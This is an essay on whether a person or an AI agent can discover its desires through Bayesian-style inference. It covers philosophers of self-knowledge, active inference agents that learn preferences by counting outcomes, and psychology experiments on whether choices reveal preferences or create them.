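If someone is watching an apple on television and half the screen turns blue, they will blame the television, not the apple. Wentworth and Lorell say that a person who feels a rush from a drug should likewise conclude that something is interfering with her rewards, not that her values have suddenly changed.

Another reader objected that nothing could settle such a question. Suppose a woman who loves singing finds it meaningless while she is ill. She could say that she values singing and that illness distorts her feelings, or that what she values is singing while healthy, and both descriptions fit everything she has ever felt.

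If illness also takes the pleasure out of food, friends and work, one general rule about illness is more compact than a separate exception for each activity. But the rule could be "illness distorts her feelings" or "she values things less when she is ill", and these are about equally short, so compactness gives little reason to choose between them. The pattern in her rewards shows that these changes have a common cause, but not whether illness changes her values or only distorts her feelings.

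The man with the escamoles faces the same problem. Suppose a friend has the same feelings but counts an aversion to insects as one of her values. Eating escamoles then goes against her values if either cause of disgust is present. Once they both know about the aversion, she gives a probability of 1 that eating escamoles goes against her values, while he gives 0.23 that it goes against his. More mouthfuls would not make them agree. If 80% of mouthfuls disgust them, as the aversion alone would predict, his probability will fall towards 0 while hers stays at 1.

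Wentworth and Lorell reply that ordinary beliefs can also concern things that no amount of data would settle completely. In the standard model of an ideal gas, the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. Someone who knew every velocity would still be slightly unsure of the temperature, but nobody concludes that talk of temperature is meaningless.

I don't think this meets the objection. The remaining uncertainty about the temperature is about 10% with 200 velocities and about 1% with 20,000, so people who start with different reasonable priors end up close together. The man and his friend end up further apart. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people with much the same rewards might reach different conclusions because their brains start with different priors. That may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't identify anything that would make one of them right.

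They could say instead that a person's own feelings settle which feelings to trust. Some people enjoy a drug and are glad to be someone who takes it, while others enjoy it and hate being someone who takes it. Perhaps the enjoyment reflects the first group's values but not the second's. But the dislike of being a drug-taker is also a feeling, and it might be an error too, perhaps a product of other people's disapproval.

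This question is about more than wording. Some people are horrified by the idea of living in a machine that would give them wonderful experiences of an unreal life, while others would accept as long as they forgot they were in it. A person who has both reactions has to decide which one to treat as interference, and by Wentworth and Lorell's own account, her rewards may not be enough to determine which.

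So their proposal supplies hypotheses and likelihoods, but it supplies a fact about a person's values only where her feelings fit one consistent pattern and she has no serious doubt about which feelings to discount. They acknowledge in the post that a Bayesian can have beliefs about the location of a dog that doesn't exist. There may often be a suitable fact about whether someone likes a food, but this seems less likely for the value of living in the real world.

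### Finding out what one wants

Philosophers who study self-knowledge disagree about whether people discover their desires. In *Knowing What One Wants*, Krista Lawlor (2009) thinks they often do, by inference. In her example, Katherine is watching her young son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. Over the following weeks she lingers over memories of holding a newborn, and feels something that could be envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant. She asks what is causing these thoughts and feelings, and one possible answer is a desire for another child. Then she notices that the child she imagines is always just like her son, so perhaps she really wants to have him all over again.

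This still allows for a posterior. Say Katherine gives probability 0.5 to wanting another child, 0.25 to wanting her son to be a baby again, and 0.25 to neither. She thinks that under these hypotheses she would imagine only children like her son with probability 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. Once she notices that she does imagine only such children, her posteriors are 0.31, 0.62 and 0.08, so wanting her son to be a baby again is now more probable than wanting another child.

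Lawlor does not claim that this method is always reliable. Katherine may feel settled once she says "I want another child", and her imaginings may change from longing to planning. But some people will accept any answer that ends the uncertainty. Someone who tests a desire by acting for a while as if she had it may also strengthen it, and then her sense of ease would be poor evidence that she had it before.

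Quassim Cassam also thinks that people can infer what they want from what they do and from their judgements, inner speech, dreams and passing feelings. A difficulty for this view is how they know about the passing feelings. If Katherine has to infer that what she felt was envy, she needs evidence for that too, and the inferences seem to have no starting point. This is less serious for a Bayesian than it looks, because Jeffrey's rule lets her update on a feeling that she is only 70% sure was envy, taking the 70% as given.

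Alex Byrne's *Knowing What I Want* starts from how people know what they believe. A person can find out whether he believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining. If he concludes from the rain that he believes it is raining, he is bound to be right about his belief, even if the rain has stopped. Byrne wants to explain knowledge of desire in a similar way. A person considers whether a cup of tea would be desirable and concludes from this whether he wants one. Reading a menu may work like this. Marcus's *Knowing what you Want* asks how a hungry diner can learn what he wants from a menu, and answers that since the diner might regret his choice, he can be mistaken and so can also have knowledge.

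Byrne's method is less secure for desire than for belief, because people can want another drink while thinking it a bad idea. This helps the case for a posterior, because if Jim can be wrong about what he wants, his desire is a fact separate from his opinion of it, and outcomes can be evidence about it. Byrne says that Jim earns his authority about wanting tea by then drinking it and looking satisfied. If he left it to go cold, we would have some reason to doubt that he had wanted it. But this evidence comes from outside the method, in which Jim considers only the tea.

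Richard Moran's view leaves the least room for fixed values that feelings could be evidence about. As Lawlor describes the view, a rational person who asks herself whether she wants something normally treats this as the question of whether it is worth wanting. She weighs the reasons, and she knows what she wants because she has just decided it. On this view, if Katherine doesn't know whether she wants another child, she hasn't yet made up her mind, and there may be nothing for her to assign a probability to. Moran allows that she could learn about a desire from evidence, for instance by believing her therapist, but he thinks she would then know it only as another person might, and would be estranged from it.

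Webber (2016) objects that Moran's account can cover desire only if people already have some other way of knowing their desires. Katherine's case suggests why, since the strength of her longing for another child is one of the reasons she has to weigh. She therefore needs to find out about the longing before she can decide what to make of it.

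## The view that desires are probabilities over outcomes

The desire-as-belief thesis equates the strength of a desire with the probability that its object is good, whereas active inference represents it by the probability of the object itself. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference to explain how brains perceive and act, and researchers now also use it to build artificial agents. Such an agent's "prior preferences" are a probability distribution over the outcomes it expects to bring about, with higher probabilities for outcomes it wants more. Since these desires are already probabilities, Bayes' rule might seem to apply to them directly, and some simulated agents do update them this way.

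### How an active inference agent chooses

An active inference agent has a model of its surroundings. It uses the model to infer its situation from what it observes and to predict what each of its possible plans would lead to. It then favours plans with a low expected free energy, G. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, divide this quantity into two parts:

G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

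The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn from a plan about things it cannot observe directly, such as which of two squares hides a hole. The log preference of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability under the prior preferences. So the agent favors plans that will reduce its uncertainty and plans that will probably lead to outcomes it prefers.

The log preference does the work of a utility. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, give a formula that turns any reward function R into prior preferences:

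P*(x) = exp(β × R(x)) / Σ exp(β × R(y)), summed over all outcomes y

β measures how strongly R motivates the agent. If we take the logarithm of both sides, we get β × R(x) plus a term that is the same for every outcome, so the log preferences rank the outcomes as R did.

If the traveller gives Cardiff utility 1, Bangkok 3/4 and Amsterdam 0, and β = 1, her prior preferences are 0.47 for Cardiff, 0.36 for Bangkok and 0.17 for Amsterdam. Adding 100 to every utility would not change these probabilities. Multiplying every utility by ten would change them to about 0.92, 0.08 and almost zero. The zero point is therefore still arbitrary, but the unit is not, because it determines how much a better outcome is worth compared with more information.

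The unit also matters for another reason. When the agent can fully observe its situation, and Q(x) is the probability of x under a plan, Da Costa and colleagues' formula for expected free energy is

G(plan) = Σ Q(x) × log[Q(x) / P*(x)], summed over outcomes x

G measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. Going to Cardiff for certain has G = log(1 / 0.47) = 0.76. A lottery over the three cities with probabilities 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17 matches the traveller's preferences exactly, so it has G = 0. An active inference agent with these preferences would choose the lottery, while an expected utility maximiser would choose Cardiff. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears in the limit as β goes to infinity, where the plans with the lowest G also have the highest expected reward.

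With weaker preferences, the difference can make an agent prefer a worse plan. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) trained agents to cross a grid of nine squares in four moves. Some came to rate unfamiliar plans that missed the goal above plans that reached it. Suppose an agent's preferences give the goal 0.92 and each of the other squares 0.01, at every step. A familiar plan passes through three other squares on its way to the goal, so its total G is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. If the agent has no idea where an unfamiliar plan leads, each step adds only 1.9, for a total of 7.6. The log preferences alone would favour the familiar plan (−13.9 against −16.4), but G also falls as the agent's predictions become more spread out. Most of the agents still reached the goal most of the time, because they chose each move by pooling all the plans that included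 it at that step.

### The frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues tested active inference on a small version of a standard computer task. The agent starts in the top left corner of a frozen lake, which is a three-by-three grid. There is a frisbee on one of two squares and a hole on the other, and at first the agent doesn't know which is which. It has 15 moves, and once it reaches the hole or the frisbee it stays there until the next attempt.

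In the main experiment, the frisbee had a log preference of 4 and the hole −4. Only the difference between these values matters, so one can be 4 even though the logarithm of a probability is never above 0. The difference of 8 makes the frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole under the agent's preferences. While the frisbee stayed on the same square, this agent averaged 99.88 points out of 100 over 200 runs of 500 attempts each.

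An agent with no preferences averaged 50.03. It explored at first, but it learned as much about the lake from finding the hole as from finding the frisbee, so it had no reason to choose one over the other. In another test, an agent that disliked the hole and was indifferent to the frisbee avoided both squares, since either might be the hole, and wandered until it ran out of moves.

Sajid and colleagues also compared active inference agents with reinforcement learning agents, which learn to maximise a numerical reward. Both kinds of agent were given the same rewards, but the active inference agents received them as log preferences. When the frisbee was worth 100 and the hole −100, the active inference agents scored 99.52 and the Bayesian reinforcement learners scored 99.77. In a task this simple, expressing the goals as rewards or as probabilities made little difference.

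### Learning preferences by counting

So far, the experimenters had chosen the agent's preferences. To let an agent learn them, Sajid and colleagues made it uncertain about its own prior preferences and gave it a Dirichlet distribution over them. This is a probability distribution over probability distributions. Suppose there are three outcomes with preferred probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The Dirichlet distribution gives each possible combination of these a weight proportional to

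p₁^(a₁ − 1) × p₂^(a₂ − 1) × p₃^(a₃ − 1)

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are counts, one for each outcome. If all three counts are 1, the exponents are zero and every combination has the same weight.

Suppose the second outcome occurs. Its likelihood is p₂, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by p₂, which raises the exponent of p₂ by one. This adds 1 to a₂ and leaves the other counts unchanged. The agent's preferred probability for an outcome, averaged over everything it still considers possible, is that outcome's count divided by the sum of all the counts.

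Here is what happens to an agent that starts with no preferences and falls into the hole five times, if each fall counts once:

| | Frisbee count | Hole count | Bare ice count | Preferred probability of the hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| After one fall | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| After three falls | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| After five falls | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

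The hole and the frisbee started out equally probable, but the hole is now six times as probable as the frisbee, so its log preference is higher by log 6 ≈ 1.8. The agent will therefore tend to choose plans that end in the hole.

A strong initial preference would only delay this. If an agent started with counts of 98 for the frisbee and 1 for each other outcome, then fell into the hole 97 times without ever finding the frisbee, it would like the hole as much as the frisbee.

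### The agent that came to prefer holes

Sajid and colleagues first ran 15 simulations in which the agents had no preferences and could learn only about the lake. These agents explored efficiently, without revisiting squares.

Sajid and colleagues then ran simulations in which the agents could learn preferences but not facts about the lake. Every preference count started at 1. Some agents happened to reach the hole first, and since nothing made them dislike it, they kept falling in and came to prefer it. Others kept finding the frisbee and came to prefer that. They describe the agent as observing its own behaviour and concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes."

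In ten more simulations, the agents learned about the lake and their preferences together. At first they explored, because every square could teach them something. After five attempts, according to the paper, the agent went straight to the hole. But the paper also describes a learned preference for three moves on safe ice followed by the goal. Because these descriptions conflict, the runs are better evidence that agents settle into a routine than of which routine it is.

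Two agents with the same prior can end up wanting opposite things because they went to different places first. Each fall makes the next one more likely, just as drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw. The Bayesian interpretation fits this poorly, because the rule for the counts treats every outcome as an independent draw with fixed probabilities, whereas an agent that acts on its new preferences changes those probabilities.

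### Stable and changing environments

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, built a larger agent called Pepper. They first trained a neural network to predict what the agent would observe, then froze the network so that only the agent's preferences could change. The counts again started at 1, and after each episode Pepper added to the counts for what it had encountered. One version learned preferences among 64 categories of state that the network had learned on its own, and another among the few kinds of reward signal.

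They ran ten Pepper agents for 50 episodes of 50 steps on a 16-by-16 frozen lake. The lake either stayed the same or changed every 40, 20 or 10 steps, or at every step. They measured exploration by comparing the paths an agent took in different episodes, using the greatest distance from a point on one path to the nearest point on the other. An agent that repeats its paths scores low.

Agents that learned preferences over states kept to a small patch of ice when the lake never changed. Their counts accumulated on the same few states, and they grew more confident that they preferred these. When the lake changed, they visited a greater variety of states, their preferences stayed vague, and they explored more.

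The agents explored most when the lake changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they went back to repeating themselves. They had learned to prefer two locations, and they walked straight to whichever was nearer, whatever the lake looked like. These results are less simple than the summary in the paper's abstract, which is that a volatile setting maintains exploration.

Different starting positions also weaken the comparison with the unchanging lake. On that lake, the agents started every episode from the same square, but on the changing lakes they started from different squares, which would make their paths differ anyway. Agents that could not learn preferences also explored more on changing lakes, so uncertain preferences cannot fully explain the extra exploration.

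The agents that learned preferences over rewards mostly came to prefer neutral ice, and how often the lake changed made no clear difference. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to the small number of reward categories and the large amount of neutral ice.

A second test used three Pepper agents in a simulated room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there. The walls were a large part of what they saw, and nothing in the experiment suggests any other reason for the preference.

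In a further version of Pepper, five agents forgot all but the preferences from their most recent episodes, and they explored more consistently. On a lake that did not change, one of them gradually lost its preference for one state and acquired a preference for another. A person might call such a shift in herself a change of taste, though the only change in the agent was which episodes it still had on record.

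### Why frequency is not desirability

Five falls in a row are good evidence that an agent often falls into holes, but they don't show that it wants to. Similarly, someone who has had a headache on 270 of the last 360 days should put the probability of one tomorrow at about 0.75, but she can still want the headaches to stop. If she followed the counting rule, every headache would make her want the next one more.

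The mathematics is sound for predicting what will happen to her. The hypotheses are the possible frequencies of her headaches, her actual frequency makes one of them true, and each hypothesis gives a likelihood for another day with a headache. Inferring "this is what I want" from "this often happens to me" requires a further premise.

It would help to assume that the agent usually gets what it wants. Suppose an agent already wants either the frisbee or the hole, thinks each equally likely, and can learn which only from its record. If it knows the lake well, it might reach the thing it wants nine times in ten and the other thing one time in ten. Five falls would then be 0.9⁵ / 0.1⁵ = 59,049 times as likely if it wants the hole, and it could be almost certain that it does. But if it doesn't know where anything is, and falls in half the time whatever it wants, the falls are equally likely on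 both hypotheses and its posterior should stay at 0.5. The counting rule gives the hole 0.75 in both cases because its result doesn't depend on why the agent fell.

The problem is even more basic for Sajid and colleagues' agents, which had no preference between the hole and the frisbee before their first fall, so the fall could not have been evidence of one. They acquired a preference because the program used the updated counts as their goals. When such an agent chooses where to go, it also chooses what it will come to want, which makes manipulation possible.

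Da Costa and colleagues describe agents that use the same kind of counts to learn how often each state leads to reward, while their preference for reward stays fixed. Suppose such an agent has log preferences of 4 for the frisbee and −4 for the hole, and starts with a count of 1 for finding each on a particular square. Going to that square has an expected log preference of 0. After the agent falls into the hole there five times, the counts are 1 and 6, and the expected log preference is 1/7 × 4 + 6/7 × (−4) = −2.9. This agent will avoid the square, while the preference learner will seek out the hole.

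The agent that avoids the square has changed only a derived desire, whereas the preference learner has changed a basic one. A Humean will say that falling gave the preference learner no reason to change its basic desire.

### The reply that success means a consistent way of life

Sajid and colleagues expected hole-seeking to look like a failure, but they argue that it is one only if somebody outside the agent has decided what counts as reward. In active inference, whether an outcome is rewarding depends on what the agent is like, so the same outcome can be rewarding for one agent and not another. On their account, the ultimate goal is to maintain a coherent way of living and to persist over time. An agent succeeds if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and maintains it, and the hole-seeking agent does this as well as the frisbee-seeking one.

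They also give a reason for an agent to prefer outcomes it can already achieve. An agent can survive the outcomes it regularly reaches, so preferring them helps it stay alive in its surroundings. This is somewhat plausible for animals. A fish that has survived for a year has spent that year in water, and continuing to prefer water would help it survive.

But survival is a weak standard for desires. People survive decades of chronic pain, boring jobs and bad marriages, all of which would build up large counts. Other outcomes, such as the birth of a child or an escape from a fire, are rare but still worth wanting. The frozen lake does not even test survival, because the program puts the agent back in the corner after every fall, whereas a creature that could not climb out would die before it came to prefer holes.

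Sajid and colleagues think their account avoids a circularity in explanations that rely on reward. In such explanations, someone goes out for coffee because it is rewarding, and we know it is rewarding because she goes out for it. Their account does explain the hole-seeking agent's behavior better than that, since the agent's first falls came before its preference for holes and produced it. But this does not show that the agent was right to want holes, or that it wanted them before those falls.

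In the paper on Pepper, Sajid and colleagues accept that preferences learned this way can conflict with objective goals, as in kleptomania. They also warn that a designer who lets an agent form its own preferences gives up the clearest means of controlling it. They would not use Pepper for self-driving cars unless someone supervised which preferences it learned.

### Whether belief and desire are still distinct

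Descriptions of active inference can make it sound as though agents have only beliefs. The agent "expects" to find the frisbee and acts to make that come true. In *Whatever next?* (2013), the philosopher Andy Clark called this picture a "desert landscape" because expectations replace both goals and rewards.

Agents that only wanted their expectations to come true could stay in a dark room, where nothing would surprise them. Colin Klein (2018) argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that this is a serious problem for purely predictive theories of motivation. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press also argue that such theories leave important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained.

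A prisoner on meagre rations may want a large dinner and be certain that he won't get one. A defender of active inference can say that people leave the dark room because they expect to eat. If the prisoner also "expects" the large dinner in this sense, he has two kinds of expectation, and one of them looks very much like a desire.

Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer more or less accept this in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022). They point out that active inference models of decision-making contain terms for what an agent wants and how strongly it wants it, although these terms are not called desires in the mathematics. They illustrate this with simulated agents that leave a dark room for different reasons.

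Torresan and colleagues describe the mathematics in a way that supports distinguishing desires from beliefs. Their agents have one distribution for where a plan will probably lead and another for where they want to be. The agent changes the first to fit what it observes and chooses actions so that what it observes will fit the second. This is the usual difference in direction of fit between belief and desire. G measures the distance between the two distributions, which would be zero if they were the same.

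This defence works for agents with fixed preferences, but it is less convincing when the preferences are learned by counting. An agent that learns preferences from outcomes also changes its second distribution to fit what it observes. It can then reduce the distance either by acting on the world or by coming to want what it already gets.

Suppose an agent is certain to fall into the hole whatever it does. If it prefers the three outcomes equally, G is log 3 = 1.1. After five falls, the preferred probability of the hole is 0.75 and G is log(1 / 0.75) = 0.29. The agent is doing much better by its own measure, although it still falls into the hole every time.

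Active inference can keep belief and desire separate, but preference learning combines them in a single distribution that responds to evidence as a belief should and guides action as a desire should. But the evidence concerns only what tends to happen to the agent, so the result seems closer to a habit than to a discovery about what the agent wants.

### Preferences from outside the agent

Preference learning is still a minor part of active inference. Torresan and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that active inference agents usually cannot learn what they should do, so someone generally has to specify their preferences in advance. They cite Pepper as one of two exceptions, and leave learning with Dirichlet counts to future work. They also say that researchers have hardly studied how the choice of preferences affects an agent's learning.

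Their own experiment suggests that the form of an agent's preferences affects how it learns and behaves a good deal. They compared four kinds of agent on the grid of nine squares, with ten agents of each kind and 200 episodes. Some agents put nearly all their preference on a single square, while others spread it over the squares nearby. Some also had a separate preference for each step, which marked out a route. All ten agents with concentrated preferences and a marked route reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents without a marked route took longer to learn and made more mistakes, but they discovered all six possible routes and learned more about the grid.

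The other exception that Torresan and colleagues cite is *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021). The agent learns its prior preferences by observing an expert, and Shin and colleagues report that this method performs comparably to established ways of inferring rewards from behaviour. It partly supplies the premise that the hole-seeking agent lacked, because an expert who knows the task reaches most outcomes on purpose, so the outcomes she reaches often are reasonable evidence of her goals. The agent, however, has those goals only because its designers gave it the expert to copy.

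## Whether choices reveal preferences or create them

The hole-seeking agent had no preference until its own falls created one, and some psychologists think people often acquire preferences in a similar way. On this constructive view, a shopper who hesitates between two lamps may not prefer either. She picks one because it is nearer the till, and later, seeing it on her desk, concludes that it was the one she liked. She feels she has discovered a preference, but she had none before she picked the lamp.

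Choices can't create preferences in every case. In *Preference change through choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) joke that the choice of "cake or death", from an Eddie Izzard sketch, is one of the last cases in which economists can count on people to have stable preferences. Choices between options that people like about equally are more likely to create preferences, and these matter to economists too. Inferring what people want from what they buy requires assuming that buying doesn't change what they want. According to *Does choice change preferences?*, economists rarely discuss this assumption.

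### Inferring an attitude from an action

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people learn their own attitudes partly by inferring them from what they do. The encyclopedia entry *Self-Perception Theory* counts this view among the most influential accounts of self-knowledge. Bem added that when someone's inner feelings are weak or unclear, she has to rely on the same outward signs a stranger would.

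Suppose a man who isn't sure whether he likes walking notices that he goes for a walk every Sunday. This is evidence that he likes it, but not if his doctor ordered the walks and he would have gone whether or not he liked walking. The inference depends on how free he thinks he was.

Cushman (2020) explains in *Rationalization is rational* that on Bem's account, only a person's view of his desires changes, not the desires themselves. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance allows the desires to change as well. Festinger thought that people find it unpleasant to have acted against their beliefs and desires. Since they can't take back the action, they relieve the discomfort by adjusting what they believe or want. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) gives the example of a smoker who hears about the dangers of smoking. He is likely to find fault with the evidence,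 or remember his 90-year-old chain-smoking grandmother, and carry on smoking. In this theory the action creates a tension rather than providing evidence, and the person relieves the tension by changing whatever is easiest to change.

To explain why minds work this way, Cushman points out that much of our behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms. These do not involve calculating from beliefs and desires, but they are useful because evolution, experience and culture have shaped them. In his example, an infant crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct. If she then explains the movement as if she had reasons for it, she will come to believe that heights are dangerous or want to avoid them, and either will serve her well. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction" because she had no such belief or desire when she pulled back.

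He thinks the process approximates Bayesian inference, like the observer's reasoning in the maze experiments. In another of his examples, women in Fiji follow a taboo against certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the taboo seafood is toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, though a few related kinds are harmless. Suppose a woman who follows the taboo gives a particular shellfish a 0.2 chance of being harmful. She thinks people like her would avoid it with probability 0.9 if it were harmful and 0.1 if it weren't. Her own avoidance then raises her probability that it is harmful to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69. She can also infer things the taboo doesn't cover, such as that she shouldn't feed the shellfish to someone who is ill.

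This is an ordinary update, because the shellfish is either toxic or not. What a new desire would be right about is less clear. Someone who recoils from a snake might come to want to avoid snakes, and Cushman claims that desires formed in this way tend to promote biological fitness. But fitness is as weak a standard for desires as survival was for the hole-seeking agent. An instinct for revenge, for example, may have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but that wouldn't make revenge worth having.

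Cushman himself says that reasoning and habit start from the same basic rewards. Explaining a habit gives a person a better idea of how to get those rewards. A tennis player who notices that she always runs to the net after serving may adopt "serve and volley" as a goal, but the goal is a means to winning points. A Humean would accept it as a derived desire.

Several psychologists and philosophers published replies. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) accepts that rationalization may make some intuitions available, but rejects the claim that it is mostly right on average. In *The rationale of rationalization*, Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020) find it unclear whether Cushman thinks beliefs and desires are real. If they are all useful fictions, inferring a desire differs less from inventing one. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation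 phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how much rationalization there is to explain.

### Why watching someone choose is not enough

Suppose a woman orders red wine more and more often. She may always have had a leaning towards red that we are gradually discovering, or each glass of red may make her more inclined to order another. Even watching her for a long time may not tell us which.

Pólya's urn, a well-known puzzle in probability, shows why this may fail. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The chance of red is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 after one red and 3/4 after two. The urn starts with no tendency towards either colour, and the draws create one. Over many draws the proportion of red settles at a value that could be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending mostly on the first few draws.

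Now take an ordinary urn in which the proportion of red balls, p, never changes. Nobody knows p, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable. Each ball goes back after the draw and nobody adds any. The probability of drawing red, red and then black is

Pólya's urn: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

Ordinary urn: the average of p² × (1 − p) over all values of p = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

The two always agree. For any sequence with r red balls and b black ones, in any order, both urns give the probability

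r! × b! / (r + b + 1)!

where r! means r × (r − 1) × ... × 1. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a general result behind this. If the order of the draws makes no difference to the probability of an endless sequence, then the sequence has exactly the probabilities it would have if each draw had the same fixed but unknown chance of being red. So even an infinitely long record of draws would not tell us which urn we had.

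We could tell the urns apart by taking out a red ball on purpose and then following each urn's rule for putting it back. Pólya's urn would then have two red balls and one black, so the next random draw would be red with probability 2/3. The ordinary urn would have the same contents as before, and we would learn nothing about p from a ball we picked deliberately, so the probability of red would still be 1/2. If we did this three times, the probability of red would be 4/5 for Pólya's urn and 1/2 for the ordinary one, whereas after three reds drawn at random it would be 4/5 for both.

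I think the lesson of de Finetti's theorem carries over to preferences. A record of someone's choices may fit a fixed taste and a taste that grew with each choice equally well. Real people get bored and have moods, so the match won't be exact, and a long record might sometimes help tell the two apart. But the woman who orders the wine has the same difficulty if she can rely only on her memory of what she ordered. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to get people to make a choice that their preferences did not guide, and then see whether they like what they chose more than they did before.

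### Brehm's free-choice experiment

The psychologist Jack Brehm began this line of research with an experiment reported in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). He asked 225 women at the University of Minnesota to rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, most of them could choose between two of the products. Brehm packed up the chosen one for them to take home, put the others out of sight and asked for a second set of ratings.

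When women had first rated the two articles similarly, the chosen one rose by 0.26 points on average and the rejected one fell by 0.66, widening the gap by 0.92. When the first ratings were further apart, the gap widened by 0.62. These figures are for women who read nothing about the two articles between the ratings, and are corrected for the tendency of extreme ratings to become less extreme. Thirty other women received an article as a gift without choosing it. Their ratings of it showed no change after Brehm applied the same correction, so owning an article did not by itself make people like it more.

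Psychologists took these results as evidence that choosing changes what people like. But the women chose for themselves, presumably in line with what they already liked, so their choices were also evidence of their existing preferences.

### How the gap can grow when nobody's liking changes

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, proved that an experiment like Brehm's will find a growing gap even if no one's preferences change. The proof assumes only that ratings measure preferences imperfectly and that choices depend at least partly on preferences.

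Suppose a hundred people each rate print A one point above print B, but 75 of them actually prefer A by two points and the other 25 prefer B by two points. Their ratings are right on average, since 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, but wrong for each person. Each person then chooses the print they prefer and rates both prints again, this time accurately.

| | People | Rating of chosen print minus rejected print, before | The same, after | Apparent change |
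|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 75 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Chose B | 25 | −1 | 2 | +3 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 |

The experimenter sees the gap grow by 1.5 points, although nobody's liking for either print changed. From each person's choice, the experimenter learned which way that person's first rating was wrong.

The proof also works without assuming that the second ratings are accurate. If preferences are stable and the ratings are unbiased, the average gap between A and B across the whole group should be the same both times. People who choose A like it more, relative to B, than people who choose B do. So in the second ratings, those who chose A must put it further ahead of B than the group's average, and those who chose B must put A less far ahead, or behind. The gap in favour of the chosen option therefore grows between the first and second ratings, whichever option people chose.

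Brehm left out the 48 women who chose the lower-rated item, but this does not solve the problem. In the example, the remaining 75 people show a rise of 1 point, while a comparison group that rated the items twice without choosing would show none, because it would still include people who prefer B. Brehm reported that the women he left out had, if anything, also changed in the direction Festinger predicted. We would expect that on Chen and Risen's account, too.

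The same mistake can occur without any ratings. Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom gave four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys a choice between two items that they seemed to like equally, and then a choice between the rejected item and a third one. The children took the rejected item 37% of the time, compared with 53% when they had not made the first choice themselves. This difference could arise even if rejecting an item did not make the children like it less. Suppose the items are an apple, a banana and a cherry, and a child takes the apple over the banana. Of the six possible orders of preference, three put the apple above the banana, and two of those three also put the cherry above the banana. If all six orders were equally likely at the start, a child with stable preferences would take the banana over the cherry only a third of the time. Chen and Risen conclude that the experiment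 used the wrong baseline of 50%, and so did not show that children or monkeys change their preferences.

Chen and Risen also ran two experiments in which students ranked fifteen art prints twice. Some students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints after the first ranking. The others made this choice after the second ranking, so it could not have affected either ranking.

| | Students | Growth in the gap if they chose between the rankings | Growth in the gap if they chose after both rankings |
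|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve choices, with one of the chosen posters as the prize | 80 | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Two choices, with both chosen posters promised | 100 | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

Students who chose last had already raised the print they would later choose, relative to the other, in their second ranking. The choice can't have caused this, and they can't have been preparing for it, because they didn't know they would have to choose between those two prints. In the first experiment, choosing before the second ranking rather than after it made no clear difference to the shift. In the second, it increased the shift by a whole place, though a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. So most of the traditional effect in the first experiment, and about half in the second, reflected preferences the students already had. Chen and Risen leave open whether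 choosing also had an effect of its own.

### Choices that preferences did not guide

Researchers have since run many experiments that control for what a choice reveals about existing preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of these, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no sign that publication bias explained it. This is good evidence that choosing affects later ratings. However, the effect is not large, and an average over many designs doesn't show what changes in the people who choose.

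Some experiments come close to the deliberate draw from the urn. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people rated holiday destinations before and after a "blind" choice. They believed they had chosen between two destinations that had appeared too briefly to read, but their preferences could not have influenced the outcome. As Cushman describes the results, people who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more, and people who thought they had chosen Thailand showed the opposite change. Chen and Risen's explanation does not apply, since the experimenters decided who had "chosen" what. In another condition, people knew a computer had made the choice, and this change did not occur.

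A related experiment suggests that the effect can last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports that people still gave higher ratings to destinations they had chosen three years earlier, but not to ones a computer had told them to choose. That comparison is weaker evidence that choosing creates preferences, because people's own choices, unlike the computer's instructions, also reflect what they already liked.

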